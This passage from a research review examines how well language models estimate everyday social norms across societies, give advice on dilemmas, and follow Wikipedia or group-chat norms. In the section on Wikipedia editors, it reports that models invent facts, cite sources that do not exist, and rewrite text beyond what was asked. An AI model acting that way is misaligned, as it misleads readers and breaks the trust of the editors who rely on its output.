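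The notices, the copied passages and the shared mistakes suggest that Grok often worked from Wikipedia's text. At launch, the articles with a notice included a public log of the changes Grok had made to the original. Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with articles that gpt-5-mini wrote from training alone, on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on Wikipedia. On a measure of vocabulary shared with Wikipedia, which runs from 0 to 1, Grokipedia scored 0.49 and gpt-5-mini's articles scored 0.26. Grokipedia was not more accurate, however. Wikipedia supported 79% of Grokipedia's claims and 86% of gpt-5-mini's, although Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long and the test used at most ten claims from each article.

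Differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia are just as hard to interpret. If Grokipedia mentioned husbands and wives equally often, the cause could be Grok's training, xAI's unpublished instructions or another source that Grok retrieved. The slant in its political articles could have the same causes. Grokipedia is therefore poor evidence of what Grok learned from the web.

The comparison with gpt-5-mini does not isolate the effect of retrieval either, because the two encyclopedias come from different models. A better experiment would have one model write the same biographies twice, once with each person's Wikipedia article provided and once without. If the gap in spouse mentions appeared only when the article was in the prompt, the model would have copied the gap from the article. If it also appeared without the article, biographies of invented people could help rule out memorised text.

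## Model judgments of everyday norms compared with human judgments

A biography shows a norm only indirectly, through what it mentions. To test a model more directly, researchers describe an act, such as laughing at a job interview, ask the model how appropriate people would find it, and compare its answer with survey responses. These surveys measure injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. The comparison applies to the model's stated answers rather than to the stories it writes.

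Early studies tested models on broad values and contested moral questions. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word and had multilingual models fill the gap in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages, but the differences matched the surveys only weakly. *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) tested English-language models on topics such as divorce and homosexuality. The models predicted moral views in other countries less accurately than earlier work had found for English-speaking people. Further training on survey data improved the estimates across countries but made the English ones worse. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

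### Everyday behaviour in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, reading and waving to a friend, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, and averaged five answers per model.

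GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages. To compare models with individuals, the researchers calculated how far each participant's ratings and four models' estimates were from the group average. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the last column shows the same comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

| Model | Average error (points) | People with a larger error | People with a larger error, after rounding |
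|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

This comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own ratings. The average rating for kissing at the cinema was 4.57. A participant who sees nothing wrong with it and answers 8 is 3.4 points from the average, even if she knows that other people object. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report the shared standard rather than their own taste. That is probably true for belching in church, but less so for kissing at the cinema.

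A 2026 follow-up from the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed most of this problem by comparing six models' estimates for the 555 scenarios with estimates from 320 people. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person, so the difference in tasks does not fully explain their lead.

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at ranking the scenarios as people did, and its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the human averages, but its average error was larger.

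GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The other three models were within 1.2 points of the human rating, so this error seems specific to GPT-4.5. But all four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there, by 2 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show plenty of kissing in cinemas but little of the annoyance it causes people sitting nearby. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but it is the considerate way to talk during a film.

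Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Some of this correlation arises because the researchers compared every model with the same human averages, so a chance error in an average affects the measured errors of all the models. But the typical standard error of those averages was only 0.32 points, so most of the correlation must come from something else, such as similar training text. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a norm exists.

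### The test in 90 societies

The American study could not show whether models' judgments reflect how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, who had all worked on that study, examined this question in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). Their benchmark was the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. Respondents used a questionnaire in a local language to rate 15 behaviours in 10 situations, 150 scenarios in all, on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

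Each model estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society, five times. The researchers calculated three main figures:

- The correlation within a society compares the model's estimates with the survey across the 150 scenarios. It is high if the model knows which acts people there find more acceptable than others.
- The correlation across societies compares them for one scenario at a time. It is high if the model knows which societies are more tolerant of that act.
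- Compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. Below 1, the model makes societies look too alike.

The table shows the averages and the share of respondents whose ratings were further from the local average than the model's estimates were.

| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies | Compression | Respondents with a larger error |
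|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 58% |

All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The researchers first found this with GPT-5, then publicly registered it as a prediction before testing the other three. The correlation across societies was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

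Chance variation in the survey explains little of this. Splitting the respondents in half gave a noise ceiling of 0.90 for the correlation across societies, far above what any model reached. Correcting for noise raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and compression to between 0.47 and 0.54.

A more serious concern is that the survey's samples were not representative. On average, 70% of the respondents in a society were students. Eriksson and colleagues found that the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples. Asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general raised its correlation across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's results on belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice also correlated well with those of representative surveys (0.73 to 0.85). No representative survey covers these everyday norms in so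 many societies, so some of the models' apparent errors may still be errors in the survey.

### Two invented societies

An invented example shows how compression differs from getting the order wrong, and why a model can do well within every society while capturing little of how societies differ.

| Scenario | Survey, society A | Survey, society B | Model, society A | Model, society B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
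| Laughing at a party | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Kissing in a park | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Eating on a bus | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Arguing at a funeral | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.1 |

The model correctly identifies which society is more tolerant of each act, but it halves every difference between the two societies, so its compression is 0.5 throughout. As a result, a visitor who asked the model about kissing in a park in society B would get the answer that people there don't mind either way, when in fact they mildly disapprove.

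Within each society, the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey is 0.99. If the model's estimates for societies A and B were swapped, the order of the societies would be wrong in all four scenarios. The correlation within each society would still be 0.91 or 0.92, because both societies approve of laughing at parties and disapprove of arguing at funerals.

Both studies can be right because they compared different things. Strimling and colleagues compared how acceptable different acts are within one society, which varies enormously. Eriksson and colleagues compared how acceptable the same act is in different societies, which mostly varies less. In Mälardalen University's announcement of the survey's results, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), the researchers stress that societies are much more similar than different. A model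 that had learned only what most people worldwide think about behavior in settings such as parties and funerals would do well on the first kind of test and fail the second.

The models also outperformed a smaller share of people in the second study, but the two studies' figures are not comparable. The second study used different scenarios, a different scale and mostly student respondents, and it averaged results that varied greatly between societies. GPT-5, for example, outperformed 5% of respondents in one society and 94% in another.

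One might hope to correct for compression by doubling every difference that a model reports. That would make matters worse, because the models often put the differences in the wrong places. Take a scenario on which GPT-5 has its average figures, a compression of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.27, and count the survey's standard deviation across societies as 1. The average squared error in the model's estimates of how far each society departs from the international average is then

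1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49 = 0.98

A model that ignored the society's name and gave every society the same rating would have an error of 1, so GPT-5's knowledge of individual societies hardly helps on such a scenario. Doubling the differences it predicts between societies raises the error to 1.43. Shrinking them further, to about 55% of their size, works best and lowers the error to 0.93. These figures are averages over very different scenarios, and the models do much better on some behaviours.

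### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

GPT-5's correlation with human judgments across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models had their higher and lower correlations on largely the same behaviours.

Eriksson and colleagues traced this pattern to vulgarity. The survey had asked respondents whether someone who disapproved of an act would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The larger the share who answered "vulgar", the better the models distinguished between societies. Societies disagree more about vulgar acts, which gives a model more to get right, but the correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was still 0.48 to 0.54 with the size of the disagreement held constant. The researchers had registered this prediction too, and the results from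 all three later models confirmed it. The correlation was close to zero for inconsiderate acts and slightly negative for senseless ones.

Their tentative explanation is that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar conduct more openly, so more of these differences appear in the training text. This would be an effect of reporting bias, since few people write about ordinary questions such as whether it is acceptable to read a newspaper on a bus.

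The models could also do well here without having read about kissing in a given country. According to Mälardalen University, societies that put more weight on tradition and group loyalty are stricter about vulgar behaviour, even when it harms nobody. A model that knows roughly how traditional a society is could guess its view of kissing from that alone, but no such general fact would help it much with newspapers. Nobody has tested either explanation against training text. The finding could also change with a different list of behaviours, since this one has only 15 and few are vulgar, although for GPT-5 it held when any one behaviour was removed.

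### Richer societies

The models made smaller errors within societies that scored higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation between development and error was between −0.52 and −0.77 after the researchers removed each model's tendency to be too strict or too lenient about a society as a whole. Models may be more accurate about rich countries because more web text comes from them.

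Eriksson and colleagues advise caution because richer societies also had norms that were easier to predict. Their norms tended to be closer to the international average, so a model could do well on them without local knowledge. Ratings in these societies also varied more from one act to another, which favors models whose own ratings are too extreme. Within a society, all four models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did. When the researchers took both properties into account, most of the link between development and model accuracy disappeared, and for two models the remainder could be due to chance. However, development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated (0.71) that the data cannot fully separate them.

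The regional results are also evidence against a simple Western advantage. The models' correlations within a society were lower in Africa (0.76 to 0.79) than in the West (0.86 to 0.91), which would fit with the models knowing the West better. However, the researchers also measured how much of a society's departure from the international average each model reproduced. All four models reproduced the most in Asia, between 26% and 44%, compared with 18% to 29% in the West. The models may describe Western societies well partly because Western norms are closer to a general picture of human norms.

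### Asking in the local language

The main prompts were in English. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers repeated the test in the language of the local survey. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates spread out more, although every model still understated the differences. Claude Opus 4.6's compression changed most, rising from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

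Asking about each country in its own language can widen the differences between a model's ratings without showing that the model knows more about the countries. If a model gives stricter ratings whenever it works in Turkish, for example, asking about Turkey in Turkish and about Brazil in Portuguese will push the two countries' ratings apart, whether or not the countries differ. To check for this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Compared with English, using each country's own language made the differences between countries match the survey more closely in two of the four models, but neither improvement was larger than its standard error.

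Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. A prompt in Arabic may bring out norms that Arabic speakers share, but the language alone cannot identify which Arabic-speaking society the question is about.

### When the prompt names no country

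Users rarely say which society they have in mind. The researchers therefore also asked the models for ratings without naming a society, and compared those ratings with each model's estimates for the 90 societies. For three of the models, the estimates for the United States were the closest match. For Claude Opus 4.6, the closest match was Australia, followed by the United States.

The models' default ratings were close to their own portrayal of American norms but not especially close to the answers Americans gave in the survey. When the researchers compared the default ratings with the survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The ratings are therefore weak support for saying that the models hold American norms by default, and Liu and colleagues' claim about GPT-4o and American norms has the same weakness.

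### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

A model might make societies look alike because it never learned how they differ, or because the prompt doesn't draw out what it learned. It might also have learned that one society is stricter than another, but not how to express the gap on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Eriksson and colleagues say their results cannot separate these explanations.

The improvement with local languages suggests that models don't use some of their knowledge when prompted in English, as Laubrock found with judgments of authorship. But compression persisted when the researchers asked directly how appropriate an act was, instead of asking for an average rating, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. It also persisted in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they typically produced a few hundred tokens of reasoning before answering. The models don't compress ratings in general,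 since they exaggerated the differences between acts.

The results of another test in the study may be better explained by a lack of knowledge. The researchers asked the models what people would have answered twenty years earlier, then compared the changes these answers implied with an older survey covering 26 of the societies. Norms had become more permissive in 56% of the scenarios that changed, so always guessing "more permissive" would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini was right in 65% of cases and the other three models in 46% to 52%. When the researchers excluded listening to music on headphones, which is well known to have become more accepted, only Gemini's estimates were still clearly related to the measured changes.

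To go further, researchers would need to examine the models' internal states, which the developers of these four do not allow. With an open model, researchers could train a probe to predict the survey averages for some societies from the model's internal states, then test it on societies left out of the training. If the probe succeeded where the model's own answers failed, the internal states contained information that the answers did not reflect. Fine-tuning a model on survey answers, as Ramezani and Xu did, is less informative because it can add new information to the model as well as bring out what was already there. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released other models, which may do better on the original test.

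### Morals drawn from stories

Written answers can express more than ratings. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the lessons that people and models stated in their own words after reading a story. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, including Egypt, Japan, Brazil and Sweden, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 texts, three people from the country matching the text's language wrote down the moral of the story. Seven models did the same after being told to answer as a native speaker who had grown up in that country.

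Wu and Piper turned each moral into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. For the human baselines, they compared morals from two people who had read the same story. The average similarity was 0.429 when both people read it in the same language and about 0.42 when they read it in different languages.

Within a language, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to people than people were to each other, with average similarities of 0.472 and 0.473. The five smaller models scored between 0.34 and 0.40. The two larger models probably benefited in the same way as GPT-4.5 in the American study, because someone who always gives a middling answer will be closer to most people than two individuals are to each other.

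The models' morals for the same story were much more alike across languages than people's were. The average similarity was 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Gemini, and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the smaller models. According to the paper's text, two smaller models varied more than people did, but its results table shows no such models. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals.

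Wu and Piper describe this as a loss of cultural variation, but their human baselines suggest that it is mostly a loss of individual variation. Two people from the same country disagreed about a story almost as much as two people from different countries, so culture accounted for only about 0.01 of similarity. Each model wrote only one moral per text, so we can't measure how much it varies within a language. If GPT-4o wrote three Swedish morals for the same text and they were nearly identical, its uniformity across languages would need no cultural explanation.

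Further evidence suggests that the models tend to write safe morals. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with whichever of ten basic values it expressed. By GPT-4o's labels, 36% of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 3% of the models'. Gemini assigned a value to almost every moral, but its labels also showed that more human morals than model morals lacked one. The models wrote more about common themes such as security and benevolence and less about power, achievement and pleasure. For the Korean novel, one person's moral was "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote about selfless love and sacrifice.

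In a separate survey with about 2,100 comparisons, readers generally preferred GPT-4o's safer morals to ones written by people. When people had written both morals, readers slightly preferred the one from their own country. Readers may prefer a model's answer simply because it is polished, so their preference is poor evidence that the answer represents their culture.

### Advice on Danish dilemmas

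*Sara og Monopolet* is a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, has advised listeners on their personal problems since 2003. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, May 2026) compares the panels' advice with that of language models on 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes. In one dilemma, a pregnant woman wants to rotate Christmas Eve between her divorced parents and her boyfriend's parents. He objects that her side of the family would then get two years out of three.

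Such dilemmas require people to apply conflicting norms, in this case fairness between households and fairness between the two sides of the family. They also have an advantage over Wikipedia as a reference, because the programme exists mainly as sound recordings and the models are less likely to have been trained on the panels' answers.

The models received only the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?" Another model then listed the actions that each answer recommended or advised against, and a third decided which actions in two lists were the same. From these matches, Kostiuk and colleagues calculated two scores:

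stated agreement = matched actions with the same verdict ÷ all actions in both lists

explicit agreement = matched actions with the same verdict ÷ all matched actions

Suppose the panel suggests eight actions and a model suggests six. Three match, and the model agrees with the panel on two of them but advises against the third. Stated agreement is 2/14, or 0.14, and explicit agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. The overall score is their average, about 0.40.

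Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model, had the highest overall score at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) scored too close together to rank, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, had the lowest score at 0.484. Agreement was higher on noisy neighbours and shared homes than on most other subjects.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Kostiuk and colleagues pooled the guests' advice into a single reference, so they report no score for how well one Dane agrees with another. Two people who gave identical lists would normally score only 0.5 for stated agreement, because each shared action counts once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. Their overall score would be 0.75, so a perfect score is not the right comparison. Mistral Small is as close to the panel as a Dane would be if guests typically score 0.55 against each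 other, but well short if they score 0.70. The researchers could measure this agreement by scoring each guest's advice against that of the other two, provided the transcripts identify the speakers reliably.

The ranking also depends partly on answer length. Each suggestion that the panel did not make lowers stated agreement, even if the guests would have thought it sensible. Mistral Small tended to give short answers, whereas the larger Mistral model tended to write long lists. Mistral Small's first place may therefore be due as much to brevity as to any understanding of Danish norms.

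The panel is an imperfect reference. Its guests are often well known and speaking in public, so they may avoid unpopular opinions. The producers also choose dilemmas that will entertain. The automatic processing also added errors. When Danish readers checked 300 of the extracted dilemmas against the transcripts, they found a problem in about a quarter, most often a missing detail that could have changed their advice.

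## Whether models can follow the norms of a particular community

Estimating how acceptable most people find an act is different from behaving as a member of a particular group would. A member has to apply the group's rules to cases that the rules don't settle, and other members then judge the result. English Wikipedia should be a favourable case for models because its editors have explained their neutrality policy at length and developers routinely train models on their articles.

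### Recognising biased passages

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could apply this policy of describing opinions without endorsing them. They used Wikipedia revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which an editor had rewritten a passage and given neutrality as the reason, so each revision provided a biased version and a neutral one. The models classified one version at a time as biased or neutral, and half of the versions were biased.

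Each prompt gave a minimal definition of neutrality, the text of Wikipedia's policy, or the policy plus a description of the kinds of bias in the collection, with or without ten labelled examples. GPT-4 did best when given the policy and no examples, with an accuracy of about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average across all models and prompts was 58%.

Supplying the policy made no significant difference for any model. Examples reduced the share of passages that GPT-3.5 called "biased" from 83% to 59% but barely changed its accuracy. Mistral Medium, by contrast, called too many passages neutral.

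The models did best when a passage contained an obviously opinionated word, such as "brilliant". But such words also led to errors when the passage was only reporting someone's opinion. For example, one sentence described an advertisement that called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". GPT-4 treated the word as the writer's own opinion and labelled the sentence biased.

The 64% figure is hard to judge without knowing how well Wikipedia's editors would do. Each label came from a single editor, and the models did not see the rest of the article. The task is also difficult for outsiders. In an earlier study, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time. GPT-4 is more than halfway from guessing to an editor's performance if a second editor would agree with the labels 75% of the time, but less than a third of the way if that editor would agree 95% of the time.

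The models are also old. The version of GPT-4 dates from January 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the far stronger models released since.

Models face a similar problem in studies of Reddit moderation. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite one in which a model given the rules of nine communities passed 92% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43% of the violations. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that models following instructions reach only moderate accuracy and struggle with rules specific to one community, as opposed to near-universal rules such as those against hate speech. *The Gray Area* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, can predict if moderators would approve or remove a comment, and finds that the wording of the prompt matters less for larger models. It also examines how often moderators disagree with one another, which limits the score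 any model could reach.

### Rewriting biased passages

Once an editor has flagged a passage, a model only has to repair it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased passages, either directly or after first writing a critique of the passage. They ran each method with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary. They then compared the words GPT-4 removed with those the Wikipedia editor had removed, ignoring very common words:

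recall = words that both removed ÷ words the editor removed

precision = words that both removed ÷ words GPT-4 removed

| Method | Told to change only what was necessary | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Direct rewrite | No | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Critique, then rewrite | Yes | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Critique, then rewrite | No | 0.89 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 removed most of the words that the editor removed (average recall 0.79), but it also removed many that the editor kept (average precision 0.37). It added about 8 words per passage and removed about 6, while editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

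In a passage that began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java", the editor replaced "Unfortunately" with "Nowadays". GPT-4 also removed "Unfortunately", but one of its rewrites attributed the decline to "changes in linguistic preferences", whereas the original said that people thought the language was out of date. Another GPT-4 rewrite removed "noted" from the description of the "noted" photographer but added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral.

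Wikipedia warns editors about the same tendency in its 2026 guideline on model-written text. It says models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change a text's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it (quoted in Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

Low precision is not always a fault, because the calculation counts one editor's revision as the only correct one. One article said that a clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which if anything strengthens the claim, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. To find out how much of GPT-4's extra editing was unwelcome, the researchers would have needed several editors to revise the same passages.

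They instead asked 147 Americans, recruited online, to compare the editors' revisions with GPT-4's more restrained ones, without knowing which was which. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot study, participants could also call the two versions equal. They did so in 21% of cases, but still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editors'.

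The participants resembled Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, and they typically got two of the three practice questions right. They may also have rewarded better grammar, since GPT-4 often fixed faults that had nothing to do with bias. Their preference is good evidence that GPT-4 writes in a way the public finds neutral. But Wikipedia's norm depends on what its editors accept, and no editors took part.

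### What editors find wrong with model text

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used models for their edits. The editors described breaches of three core policies:

- **Neutrality:** Models praise their subjects, with phrases such as "it's one of the best".
- **Verifiability:** They cite no source, an unreliable commercial site or a source that does not exist.
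- **No original research:** They invent facts, especially about obscure subjects.

These complaints fit the reason editors gave for the 2026 ban. According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, the editors said that model text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies.

Experienced editors could still get good results from a model because they knew what to reject. One editor with 20 years of experience said he knew in his "gut" what belonged in Wikipedia, and predicted that a new user would "just accept, accept, accept". A newcomer said he had read a model's draft several times but could not tell which parts were unwanted until another editor pointed them out.

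Other editors reacted accordingly. One occasional contributor received a complaint about model-written text as soon as he posted his draft. But a veteran won praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done, and another veteran reported that nobody noticed he had used a model because he rewrote the output so heavily.

The sample is small and includes only a few newcomers, and success is self-reported. But the interviews show something the experiment could not measure, which is that much of what these editors know is not in the policy pages. A model given every page may therefore still lack that knowledge. The veterans' acceptable edits are also weak evidence that the model followed the norm, because the veterans did part of the work themselves.

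### Norms that a newcomer has to learn on the spot

Wynn and colleagues argue that training on text cannot be enough for a model to follow a particular group's norms. They treat those norms as the rules the group's members currently enforce. Such rules change quickly, differ between groups and are often arbitrary, like dress codes. A newcomer therefore needs what they call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which rules a group enforces.

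Editors of the German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to ban model-written text, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders risk a permanent block. A model whose training text ended in 2025 could not have learned this rule or the one the English edition adopted in March. But other norms last much longer, and Wikipedia's earliest ones still dominated its network of rules after fifteen years. The argument is therefore strongest for recent, local and unwritten norms.

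To test normative competence separately from knowledge, Wynn and colleagues invented 48 rules that a model was unlikely to have encountered as norms. Some required a symbol, a set number of paragraphs or a fixed phrase, such as "(end)" at the end of every message. Others replaced ordinary words with made-up ones, such as "plok" for "therefore".

The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, joined two GPT-5-nano agents in answering 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of debate on each. The two established agents knew the rule and always followed it. If the newcomer's message also followed it, they shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer's answers more accurate. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often in later questions.

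With only a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. The researchers then added a module, in which a second model edited the newcomer's messages before the others saw them. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match the patterns in earlier conversations.
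- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the rule and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that followed the rule with ones that met a refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe the rule is.

These methods helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit was the most successful design and followed the rule about 61% of the time. Averaged over the designs, the rate was 69% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing and about 35% with GPT-5 Nano or Qwen3 8B. Rules that needed one small insertion were the easiest (61%), while those that required an exact number of something were among the hardest (17%). With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a rule to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed a rule of the same form for "zorbax" only 2% of the time. The model had therefore not simply learned how to spot a required opening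 word.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a component designed for norms. Their comparison does not quite show this, because the modules' prompts also contained a hint, which was either an instruction to match the others' patterns or a statement that a hidden rule existed. The newcomer without a module received only general advice to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion. A fairer test would give that newcomer the same hint but no module.

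### Copying habits along with the norm

People in real groups have their own habits, which a newcomer need not adopt. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave individual established agents extra behaviours that nobody enforced. In one case, the only rule was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. In general, the combinations of module and model that followed the true rule most often also copied the most irrelevant habits.

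The set-up partly explains this result. Direct Edit was instructed to match the patterns in the conversations, which included the habits. Copying everything was also a sensible strategy, since an unnecessary star carried no penalty and a missing symbol could lead to a refusal. The modules that compared accepted and rejected messages copied somewhat less, as one would expect if they made some use of the sanctions.

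The researchers answer the second objection with their next experiment. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that used up many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet might have no room left for the answer or the required symbol. In an earlier study that Wynn and colleagues cite, preschool children copied pointless actions less when copying had a drawback. The models did not adjust this way. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, each by more than half for Gemma 4 31B.

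The experiments are weak evidence of how a capable model would fare among people. The newcomer was far smaller than the leading models, although larger ones did some of the editing. Real norms usually relate to a group's purposes, which gives a newcomer more clues than "plok" does. People also tend to show disapproval in several ways, not by repeating the same two words. Some of the failures may have been in carrying out the rule rather than discovering it. For example, a model might realise that the others always use "true" exactly twice and then miscount.

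### Unstated norms in group chats

Two benchmarks from the company Humalike use more realistic norms. In *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a model reads a group chat whose members follow an unstated norm, then writes the next message. The members might answer bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, or reply to yes-or-no questions with a single word. The benchmark has 38 such chats. Each model replied to each chat three times and passed if at least two replies followed the norm.

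With an ordinary prompt, the eight models passed 33% of the chats on average. Instructing them to fit the group's tone and habits did not help (32%). Telling them that there might be a repeated pattern or norm relevant to the latest message raised the average to 46%, but the effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 82%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by 10.5 percentage points.

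Gemini and Claude Fable 5 therefore had difficulty mostly with treating the conversation as evidence of a rule, and neither had to be given the rule itself. This supports the suspicion that a hint explains part of the gain in Wynn and colleagues' experiment.

The pass rates do not show how often models would offend real groups. Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats in which a typical assistant's reply would break the norm, so a model that ignored the group was bound to do badly. They also had a Gemini model judge all the replies, including Gemini's own. With 38 chats, the margins of error are wide.

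LoSoNA ends after one reply, so it cannot test how a model responds to disapproval. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) had six models join live chats as newcomers. Each chat lasted up to eight turns and included three or four other members, played by Gemini 3 Flash, who followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it. Each model went through 1,000 chats.

After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns 84% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%. The other four models ranged from 72% for Gemma 3 27B to 58% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across models, such repairs followed direct criticism in 80% of cases and mocking imitation in 61%. An apology does not prove that a model has understood the norm, since it may be responding only to signs of annoyance.

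Jacniacki and Bilski also examined whether the models learned a norm by observing other members. They counted how many times other members had demonstrated the norm before the model, as the newcomer, first broke it, and compared this count with the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more demonstrations were associated with a smaller share of later breaches (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). For the other four models, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

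This pattern suggests that the model learns from demonstrations, but it could also occur because some norms are easy to follow. If a norm is easy, the first breach will tend to come after many demonstrations, and further breaches will be rare, even if the model learned nothing from the demonstrations. Randomly varying the number of demonstrations for the same norm would distinguish between the two explanations.

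The clearest result is that models follow some norms more reliably than their opposites. They complied 99% of the time when a group used informal address, but only 64% of the time when it used formal address. They were also better at giving long answers than short ones. A model can therefore appear to have learned a group's norm when the group only shares the model's default style. Testing each norm together with its opposite shows when this has happened.

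SCENE shares a weakness with LoSoNA. Models played the other members and judged the outcome, so success means fitting in with a model's version of a group of friends or colleagues.

### Predicting who will object

Members of a group do more than obey its norms. They also know when to object to a breach and when to let it pass. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, call the shared expectations about this metanorms. Bicchieri is one of the authors, and the study applies her distinction between empirical and normative expectations. (Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), for example, it covers cases in which a bystander punishes other bystanders for failing to punish.)

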